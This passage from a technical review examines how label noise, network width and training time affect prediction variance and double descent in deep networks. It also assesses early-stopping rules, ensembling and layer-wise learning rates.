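Litman and Guo (2026) offer a more ambitious explanation in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*. They argue that training puts much of the label noise where it cannot affect test predictions. They consider patterns of error across the whole training set. Patterns that produce a gradient at some point, and so move the weights, make up what they call the signal channel, and those that never produce a gradient make up the reservoir.

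They prove that noise in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction, because a test prediction changes only if the weights change, and this noise never changes the weights. The proof allows the network's features to change by any amount during training. It assumes infinitely small training steps and outputs that are twice differentiable in the weights. ReLU networks don't strictly meet the second assumption. A further result, which splits the test error into a part from the true pattern and a part from the noise, also requires squared loss.

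The trouble is that a pattern which never moves the weights never changes the training predictions either. Noise in the reservoir is noise that the network has not fitted. For squared loss, one can see this from the quantity that defines the reservoir. If $h$ is a pattern of error and $r$ is what training leaves of it, then

$$h^\top W h=\frac n2\big(\|h\|^2-\|r\|^2\big)$$

where $W$ is a matrix that records how much loss training has removed in each direction. The reservoir consists of patterns for which this is zero, so that $r$ is as large as $h$. A pattern that the network fits completely has $r=0$ and the largest possible value. Memorised wrong labels are therefore as far from the reservoir as they can be.

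The reservoir cannot explain a fall in variance after the network has started to memorise. Litman and Guo write that training rotates label noise into the reservoir, but $W$ is a sum of squares accumulated since training began, so it can only grow and the reservoir can only shrink. This means that noise that has already moved the weights cannot return to the reservoir.

Fitted noise may have only a weak effect on test predictions. If the features stay fixed, Litman and Guo's formula for the variance has the same form as in the linear models. The contribution of each pattern of noise rises as the network fits it, towards a limit set by how strongly that pattern affects the test predictions. If the limit is low for most patterns, overfitting is benign. But variance can fall only if the features change in a way that weakens the influence of noise already fitted. Features can change a lot. In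 one of Litman and Guo's experiments, the matrix of similarities between training examples moved by as much as 4.8 times its initial size. It is still an open question whether such changes make memorised labels less influential.

They also argue that random batches slow the growth of noise. After training time $T$ with step size $\eta$ and batches of $b$ examples, noise moves the test predictions by at most an amount of order

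$$\frac{T}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\eta T}{b}}$$

compared with $T$ for a real pattern. Both terms grow with $T$, so this explains why noise accumulates slowly, not why its effect would shrink. The bound also assumes that replacing two training examples barely alters the gradient on either of them. That is doubtful for a memorised label, whose gradient is close to zero if the example was in the training set and large if it was not.

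Litman and Guo's own example with 20 per cent label noise shows ordinary overfitting. Training loss vanished while test loss kept growing, and the signal channel contained the wrong labels along with the real structure. They give formulas for variance but do not compare them with the spread of repeated runs on noisy labels. One could do this for a small network by computing the predicted effect of the noise on each test image at every epoch, then retraining with new wrong labels and checking whether the predictions spread out by that amount.

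### Measuring the reach of a wrong label

All these explanations would be easier to judge if someone measured how much memorising one image's label affects the network's predictions on other images. Redrawing all the labels at random is an inefficient way to measure this, because with 20 per cent noise and ten classes, a given training image receives a particular wrong label in only 2 per cent of runs.

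A better experiment would use 500 training images, with one wrong label chosen for each. Each image would carry its wrong label in a random half of 40 runs and its correct label in the other half, while the rest of the training set stayed the same. For each of the 500 images, the experimenter would find the ten most similar test images and record how much more often the networks gave them the wrong label when the training image carried it. If networks give the wrong label about 10 per cent of the time, the difference for one training image and one test image has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Averaging over the 500 training images reduces the standard error to about 0.4 points, which is precise enough to follow the effect from epoch to epoch.

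The effect of each wrong label should rise as the networks memorise these labels. If it then falls along with the variance while the networks still fit the training labels, they are confining their memorised errors to fewer images, as the accounts based on separation and benign overfitting require. If the variance falls but the effect stays the same, the better explanation is that slower runs are catching up with faster ones.

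## How do noise level and network width change the variance?

Most studies of variance in deep networks compare fully trained networks of different widths instead of following the same networks from epoch to epoch. Neal and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), without adding label noise. Both bias and variance fell as the networks got wider, even with only 100 training digits. Variance due to optimisation shrank, while variance due to sampling rose slowly and levelled off. On the full MNIST data, early stopping did not change the trend.

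### A bell-shaped curve over width

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 with 2 to 64 filters in the narrowest layers (the standard network has 16). As width increased, bias fell and variance followed a bell-shaped curve. They found the same pattern with other architectures and on MNIST and CIFAR-100.

With correct labels, the variance was too small to make the test loss rise as width increased. For example, if bias falls by 0.10 between two widths and variance rises by 0.03, the test loss still falls. When Yang and colleagues gave 10 or 20 per cent of the training images random labels, the variance grew enough for the test loss to fall, rise and fall again as width increased.

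Deeper ResNets had lower bias but higher variance, although the differences in variance were only about 0.01. So making a network larger does not always lower its variance, even though widening it beyond the peak does.

### Why variance peaks even with correct labels

Random-feature regression, in which only the second layer learns, offers two explanations for a peak in the variance. Adlam and Pennington study the case where the numbers of inputs, random features and examples are all large and of similar size. Without a penalty on large weights, the variance becomes infinite when there are as many features as examples. Then only one set of second-layer weights fits every label. These weights are usually very large, and they depend on both the features and the examples.

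The variance term that becomes infinite is the interaction between sampling and initialisation, so averaging over either one removes the peak. This term is present even if every label is correct. Label noise adds a second infinite term, which fits the finding that noise makes double descent easier to see in deep networks.

The other explanation needs no interaction. Yang and colleagues analyse a linear network with $d$ inputs, $p$ random features and far more examples than inputs. With correct labels, so many examples leave initialisation as the only source of variance. If $p$ is less than $d$ and the penalty is tiny, the network learns everything about the $p$ directions that its random first layer passes on and nothing about the rest. Each run keeps a different random set of directions, which gives

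$$\text{squared bias}=\Big(1-\frac pd\Big)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac pd\Big(1-\frac pd\Big)$$

The variance is $(p/d)(1-p/d)$. It peaks at $p=d/2$ and vanishes once $p$ reaches $d$, because every run then keeps all the directions. The total loss, $1-p/d$, falls steadily as $p$ increases to $d$, so it has no peak.

### The part of the variance that noise adds

Xue and colleagues add label noise of variance $v$ to this model. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty (scaled by the number of examples per input), and $s$ the strength with which the first layer passes on a given direction. The network fits a fraction $a=s/(s+\lambda)$ of whatever the training labels contain along that direction, whether pattern or noise. One can then write their result as

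$$\text{test loss}=\underbrace{(1-\mathbb{E}a)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(a)}_{\text{clean variance}}+\underbrace{\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]}_{\text{noise variance}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{dv}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. Widening the network strengthens every direction, so $a$ approaches 1. The clean part of the variance rises and falls, but the noise part keeps growing towards $\kappa$. Doubling the number of examples halves the noise part.

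The table evaluates these formulas for $\lambda=0.5$. The noise part is the total variance minus the clean part.

| $p/d$ | Squared bias | Clean variance | Total variance, $\kappa=0.1$ | Test loss, $\kappa=0.1$ | Test loss, $\kappa=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.104 | 0.122 | 0.622 | 0.698 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.367 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.028 | 0.082 | 0.161 | 0.379 |
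| 3 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.112 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.094 | 0.412 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.096 | 0.475 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 |

At $\kappa=0.1$, total variance rises, falls and rises again as the network gets wider, but the test loss rises only slightly at the end. At $\kappa=0.5$, the test loss is lowest when the width is about twice the input dimension, and then rises by a third. Xue and colleagues call this rise in very wide networks the "final ascent".

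A stronger penalty makes the final rise in loss steeper, even though one would expect it to protect the network from noise. With $\kappa=0.5$ and almost no penalty, the loss falls to 0.5 at $p=d$ and stays there. With $\lambda=0.5$, it dips to 0.379 before rising to 0.5. The rise is steeper because the penalty lowers the loss at medium width but not at infinite width, where the features are so strong that a fixed penalty has no effect.

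In this model, the final rise in loss therefore happens only because the penalty is kept fixed, which makes it too weak for very wide networks. The loss along any direction is lowest when $a=1/(1+\kappa)$. If the penalty instead grows in proportion to the width, with $\lambda=\kappa p/d$, an infinitely wide network reaches exactly that value in every direction. Its loss is then $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, or 0.333 for $\kappa=0.5$, which is the lowest possible at any width.

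The model also requires extreme noise. With 100 examples per input, $\kappa=0.5$ means a noise variance of 50, compared with 1 for the correct labels. Xue and colleagues still found the rise in simulations with more ordinary ratios of 0.5 to 4 examples per input. When both the penalty and the number of examples per input were small, however, the noise part rose and then fell as width increased, and the final rise never occurred.

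### Final rises in trained networks

Xue and colleagues also looked for the final rise in variance in real classifiers. They trained two-layer networks, each on a twentieth of MNIST, and ResNet34s, each on a fifth of CIFAR-10, using squared loss and symmetric label noise. As width increased, the variance rose and then fell, and at higher noise levels it then rose again, as in the theory.

The penalty and the amount of training data also had the predicted effects. On CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent noise, the test loss showed ordinary double descent over width with a penalty of 0.0005, but rose again in the widest networks with a penalty of 0.001. With 60 per cent noise, the test loss rose in the widest networks when they trained on a twentieth of the data, but not when they trained on half of MNIST or a fifth of CIFAR-10.

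The kind of noise also matters. On the full CIFAR-10 training set with cross-entropy, asymmetric noise caused a final rise at both 30 and 40 per cent, while symmetric noise at 40 per cent did not. The theory doesn't cover this difference because it uses numerical labels whose errors average to zero.

Training methods designed for noisy labels did not remove the rise. One of them, ELR, pulls a network's predictions towards a running average of its earlier ones. With ELR, the rise appeared at 40 per cent symmetric noise on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, whereas ordinary training showed none at 60 per cent noise on a fifth of the data. Xue and colleagues see these methods as a strong form of regularisation, which would explain the result, but they did not measure variance under ELR. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar final rise in networks that learn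 to reconstruct noisy inputs without labels, but does not establish its cause.

These experiments used the same penalty at every width, so they don't show whether the widest networks would still do worse if the penalty were tuned for each width. The theory gives reason to doubt that they would.

### Is training longer like adding width?

Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesize that greater width and longer training both raise effective model complexity. This suggests that variance should also rise and fall over the epochs.

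Random-feature models partly support this. Pezeshki and colleagues show that stopping a linear model's training after time $t$ at learning rate $\eta$ is roughly equivalent to adding $1/(\eta t)$ to the penalty, so training longer weakens the effective penalty, as widening does. Either change moves $a$ in the formula above towards 1, which lowers the bias and raises the noise part of the variance.

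The clean variance follows a bell-shaped curve here too. When $p=2d$ and the effective penalty shrinks from infinity to zero, as it would during training without any other penalty, the clean variance rises from zero to about 0.036 and then returns to zero. With very little noise ($\kappa=0.02$), total variance rises to about 0.043 and then falls to 0.02.

With more noise, the late fall in variance disappears. At $\kappa=0.1$, total variance rises throughout training because the noise part grows by more than the clean part falls. To explain epoch-wise double descent, the late fall would have to appear when noise is added, since Nakkiran and colleagues saw double descent only after adding label noise. Random-feature models can produce a late fall in variance, but mainly at noise levels where deep networks show no second descent.

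Variance from labels is a more direct counterexample, because more width lowers it and more training raises it in the same model. For linear regression with many more features than examples, *TPV* (Arpit, 2025) gives this variance as about $vn/d$, where $d$ is now the number of features, all uncorrelated and with variance 1. With $n = 100$ examples and a noise variance of $v = 1$, it is about 0.1 for 1,000 features and 0.01 for 10,000. At any fixed number of features, it only rises during training.

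The noise part can fall in Arpit's example and rise in Xue and colleagues' because extra width has a different effect in each. Xue and colleagues' random features recombine a fixed set of $d$ inputs, so beyond $p=d$ extra width adds no new directions. In Arpit's example each extra feature is a new input, so the fitted noise spreads over more directions, most of which have little effect on any one test prediction. Arpit argues that wide deep networks are also less sensitive to label noise, but the measure used describes small changes around one trained network, not the spread between networks trained from scratch.

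The shape of a width curve also depends on when training stops. In Bodin and Macris's model, the peak in test loss over width appears only after a certain training time. If effective complexity determines variance in deep networks, the width with the highest variance should get smaller as training continues, because longer training lets narrower networks fit all the labels. A wide network's variance should then fall once the peak has moved below its width. Saving the predictions of several networks per width at every epoch would show whether the peak moves this way.

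A width curve recorded only at the end of training cannot show whether a network's variance rose and then fell during training. Suppose narrow, medium and wide networks finish with variances of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.10. The wide network's variance may have climbed steadily to 0.10, or reached 0.30 and come back down. The width curve would have the same bell shape either way. The networks are also separate, so the wide one never passes through the medium one's state and doesn't have to undo what the medium one memorised.

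## Can variance be predicted or reduced in practice?

Measuring variance takes several trained networks and a test set. Zhang and colleagues found that zero-one variance and test error rise and fall together, so they looked for a substitute for variance that needs only one network and its training images. Other researchers have tried to reduce the variance, or the peak in test error, by averaging networks or training some layers more slowly.

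### Optimisation variance

The substitute is called optimisation variance. It measures how much a network's output depends on which batch it happens to train on next. Suppose the network has weights $\theta_q$ after epoch $q$. The experimenter takes a batch $B$, works out the update $g(B)$ that the optimiser would make, applies it to a copy of the network, and records the copy's class scores for an image $x$. Repeating this from the same starting weights with other batches gives a set of score vectors $f_B=f(x;\theta_q+g(B))$ with average $\bar f$. Zhang and colleagues define

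$$\mathrm{OV}_q(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_B\|f_B-\bar f\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_B\|f_B\|^2}$$

and average it over 1,000 random training images. They found that ten batches were enough for a good estimate. On 50,000 images, this adds less than a tenth to the cost of an epoch, if computing a gradient takes about three times as long as making a prediction.

The division is needed because scores grow during training, and the same spread matters less when scores are large. Suppose two batches early in training lead to scores of (0.3, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.3). The top class depends on the batch, and the optimisation variance is 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. If the scores are later (5.2, −5.2) and (4.8, −4.8), the numerator is still 0.08, but both batches give the same top class and the ratio is only 0.0016. Zhang and colleagues report that without the denominator, the measure no longer indicates test error, especially early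 in training.

Gradient variance is a simpler measure, the spread of the updates themselves, $\mathbb{E}\|g-\bar g\|^2$. For small updates, the numerator of optimisation variance is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\|J^\top(g-\bar g)\|^2$$

where $J$ contains the slope of each score with respect to each weight. Two batches can push the weights in different directions and still change the scores in the same way. Gradient variance counts that as disagreement, but optimisation variance does not. In the experiments, gradient variance followed test accuracy less closely, and its values were not comparable between networks of different sizes.

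Optimisation variance also differs from variance across training sets, because it measures variation over only one training step from one set of weights. It can be close to zero even when separately trained networks disagree. It also depends on the learning rate. With small steps of plain gradient descent, dividing the learning rate by ten divides optimisation variance by about a hundred for the same network. A sudden drop in optimisation variance when the learning rate is lowered therefore does not show that the network has improved.

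### Stopping without a validation set

Zhang and colleagues compared optimisation variance with test accuracy rather than with the variance between runs. The two curves were usually close to mirror images, even without label noise or double descent. VGG16 on CIFAR-100 was a partial exception, because its optimisation variance showed no clear double descent.

To turn the measure into a stopping rule, they smoothed it with a moving average over 10 epochs and stopped training when the average had not improved for 10 epochs. They tested the rule on their six pairings of network and data set with 10 and 20 per cent label noise, using Adam and stochastic gradient descent at two learning rates each. They left out the one setting in which training was unstable. For comparison, they applied the same 10-epoch patience directly to test accuracy.

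The two rules usually stopped at similar epochs. In one of the exceptions, one rule stopped near epoch 40 and the other near epoch 100, but the test errors at the two points were close. However, the comparison rule also stops once accuracy has failed to improve for 10 epochs, so it can miss a second descent. The experiment therefore shows that optimisation variance can be used to find a good early stopping point, but it does not show that stopping there beats training to the end.

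Optimisation variance also predicted test accuracy across widths. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without label noise at eight widths, from a quarter of the standard number of filters to twice that number, and found a correlation of −0.94. But accuracy improved as the networks got wider, so the number of filters would probably have predicted it about as well. They found no strong correlation across very different architectures, such as VGG and ResNet, so the measure can help to choose an epoch but not an architecture.

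Label Wave, the rule mentioned earlier that counts changed predictions on the training images, is simpler. It also uses smoothing and some patience to find the count's first low point. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* reports that after this point a ResNet-18 could no longer consistently classify more than half of the correctly labelled training images over eight consecutive epochs. Memorising wrong labels evidently disturbs the predictions for other images too. The count later falls again as the network comes to fit individual labels.

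In tests with several architectures, data sets and kinds of noise, accuracy at the epoch chosen by Label Wave was within one percentage point of accuracy at the best epoch. (The results table contains at least one mistake, because for two settings it lists a higher accuracy for the chosen epoch than for the best one.) On CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent symmetric noise, Label Wave reached 81.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.3 per cent when 5 per cent of the data was held out for validation and 77.4 per cent when 30 per cent was held out. Much of this advantage probably comes from training on more images.

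Label Wave does not work with very little or no label noise, because its count of prediction changes may have no useful low point. It also stops before any second descent in test error. With 5 per cent noise, the ResNet18s of Stephenson and Lee had their lowest test error at the end of training, so a rule that stopped at the first minimum would have left them with a higher test error.

### Averaging networks that share wrong labels

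Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces variance directly, but most people have only one training set, so all their networks would learn from the same wrong labels. Rath-Manakidis, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2022), in *Reduction of Variance-related Error through Ensembling*, tested how much this matters. They drew several sets of wrong labels for CIFAR-10 and trained several networks on each set. They then formed ensembles either from networks trained on the same set or from one network per set. Both kinds of ensemble used the same pool of networks, so any difference between them came mainly from the grouping.

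Ensembles whose members were trained on the same wrong labels reduced the peak in test error almost as much as ensembles whose members had different wrong labels. The difference tended to be statistically significant but was small at 10, 20 and 30 per cent noise. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues conclude that near the peak most of the variance comes from the initialisation and other randomness in training, and only a small part from which labels are wrong.

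Labels can account for most of the variance even when sharing them across networks makes little difference, because averaging over initialisations also reduces the interaction between initialisation and labels. Suppose the images are fixed and one network has a squared-loss variance of 0.20, of which 0.04 comes from the initialisation alone, 0.01 from the wrong labels alone, and 0.15 from their interaction. Averaging six networks gives a variance of 0.01 + 0.19/6 = 0.042 if they share the same wrong labels, and 0.20/6 = 0.033 if each has different ones. The labels and their interaction with the initialisation still account for 0.16 of the single network's variance, or four fifths of the total.

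The experiment therefore shows that a given set of wrong labels does not push all networks towards the same mistakes, but wrong labels could still cause substantial variance. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues saw no double descent on CIFAR-10 without label noise, which suggests the interaction is important. They made the comparison mainly with narrow networks that could only just fit their training set, so the balance may be different in wide networks late in training.

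Small networks with shared wrong labels also made good use of their weights. At 10 per cent noise, the results for ResNet18 were:

| | Total weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| One network, width 64 | 11.2 million | 13.1% |
| Six networks, width 6 | 0.6 million | 13.0% |
| Six networks, width 10 | 1.6 million | 11.6% |
| Six networks, width 26 | 11.1 million | 9.2% |

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained much larger ensembles on CIFAR-10, with 64 five-layer convolutional networks at each width. All the networks had the same wrong labels, at a noise level of 20 per cent. The test error of single networks had a peak as width increased. Averaging the predicted probabilities of 32 or 64 networks removed the peak, so the error fell steadily with width. Averaging this many networks leaves bias and the variance that comes from the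 shared data, and neither was large enough to cause a peak.

With completely random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in cross-entropy without removing it. Cheng and Spiegel compared networks of different widths after a fixed number of steps, so their results support those of Rath-Manakidis and colleagues but do not show how variance changes over the epochs.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, do follow the epochs, in language models trained repeatedly on the same web text without added noise. For $E$ models trained on shared data, they write the squared loss of the average prediction as

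$$\text{loss}=C_{\text{cross}}+\frac{C_{\text{self}}-C_{\text{cross}}}{E}$$

where $C_{\text{self}}$ is the expected squared error of one model and $C_{\text{cross}}$ is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input. Averaging shrinks only the second term. In their random-feature theory with noiseless labels and as many features as examples, this term keeps growing late in training while $C_{\text{cross}}$ stays bounded, so a larger ensemble can often train for longer before its loss starts to rise.

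In the language models, the part of the cross-entropy that averaging could remove was also roughly proportional to $1/E$ at a fixed step, where $E$ is the number of models averaged. This part barely changed over the first 1,000 steps but had grown about tenfold by epoch 40. The ensembles averaged scores, which leaves the bias unchanged under cross-entropy, so this growth is a rise in the variance between models trained on the same text. Ensembles also reached their lowest loss later, and according to the fitted curve, the best stopping epoch for four models was about 45 per cent later than for one.

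These models overfit in the ordinary way, with no second descent, so they don't show whether variance falls late in training on wrong labels. They do show that the best epoch for a single network can be too early for an ensemble, so when averaging several networks it is better to choose the stopping point from the ensemble's loss.

### Slower training for the later layers

Heckel and Yilmaz try to remove double descent by making all parts of the network learn at similar speeds. In their five-layer convolutional network, the outputs were most sensitive to changes in the last layer's weights, so with one step size for the whole network, that layer learned much faster than the others.

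Heckel and Yilmaz trained the network on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent label noise and reduced the step size of the last layer only. This eliminated the double descent and lowered the best test error reached by early stopping. For ResNet-18, they reduced the step size in the later half of the layers, which also eliminated the double descent. They call the improvement in early-stopped error significant for both networks, but show it only in plots.

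They did not measure bias and variance after changing the step sizes, so the method may improve test error without lowering the final variance, as it does in their linear model. They also did not report slowing the earlier layers or the whole network by the same factor. Such a control would show whether the benefit comes from equal learning speeds or from a slower last layer taking longer to memorise wrong labels.

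There is separate evidence that the later layers are more vulnerable to wrong labels. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* trained a ResNet-18 on noisy CIFAR-10 labels for different numbers of epochs, then froze the layers up to a chosen depth and retrained the rest on correct labels. The later layers were at their best after fewer epochs than the earlier layers and deteriorated more with further training.

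Progressive early stopping gives each part of the network its own training time. It trains the whole network for 25 epochs, then freezes the earlier layers, resets the last block and the output layer to random weights, and trains those for 7 epochs. Finally, it resets the output layer alone and trains it for 5. With 20 per cent symmetric noise, accuracy rose from 82.6 per cent with ordinary early stopping to 85.9 per cent. With 50 per cent noise, it rose from 70.8 to 75.9 per cent. The method also resets layers and changes the optimiser, so the separate stopping times may not account for the whole improvement.

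Chou and colleagues found that the features from the earlier layers of their ResNet18 got worse while test accuracy was falling, so a last layer that learned too fast was not the only problem. They did not vary the step sizes of individual layers. Neither the layer-wise step sizes nor the stopping rule based on optimisation variance appears to have been independently replicated in 2025 or 2026. Repeating both on the same networks, with several runs per setting, would show whether the gains are larger than the usual differences between runs.

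### When a clean validation set is simpler

If someone can check the labels of about a thousand images, a clean validation set is usually simpler. It measures accuracy directly, works at any noise level, and can be used to compare architectures, step sizes and ensembles. It can also show a second descent if training continues long enough.

A thousand images are enough to find a good epoch, though not always the best one. Suppose that the network is right at one of two epochs and wrong at the other on 10 per cent of the images. The difference in measured accuracy then has a standard error of about one percentage point. A rise in test error of several points will be obvious, and if the difference is too small to detect, choosing the worse epoch adds little error.

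The validation labels do not have to be correct if their noise is symmetric, because symmetric noise only rescales the test error. At a noise level of 20 per cent with ten classes, about 30 per cent more images give the same precision as correct labels. Cross-entropy is not guaranteed to rescale in this way, because its value on noisy labels depends on the probabilities of all the classes, as Cheng and Spiegel show. Asymmetric noise can also mislead, since a network that has learned to label cats as dogs may score well against labels with the same mistake.

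Holding out 1,000 of 50,000 images uses little of the training data. After choosing the epoch, one can also retrain on all the images for the same number of epochs, although Zhang and colleagues note that the best stopping point may change. When only a few thousand images are available, holding some out takes a larger share of the training data, and Zhang and colleagues consider optimisation variance most useful in this case. Optimisation variance still followed test accuracy when they trained a small convolutional network on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 images.
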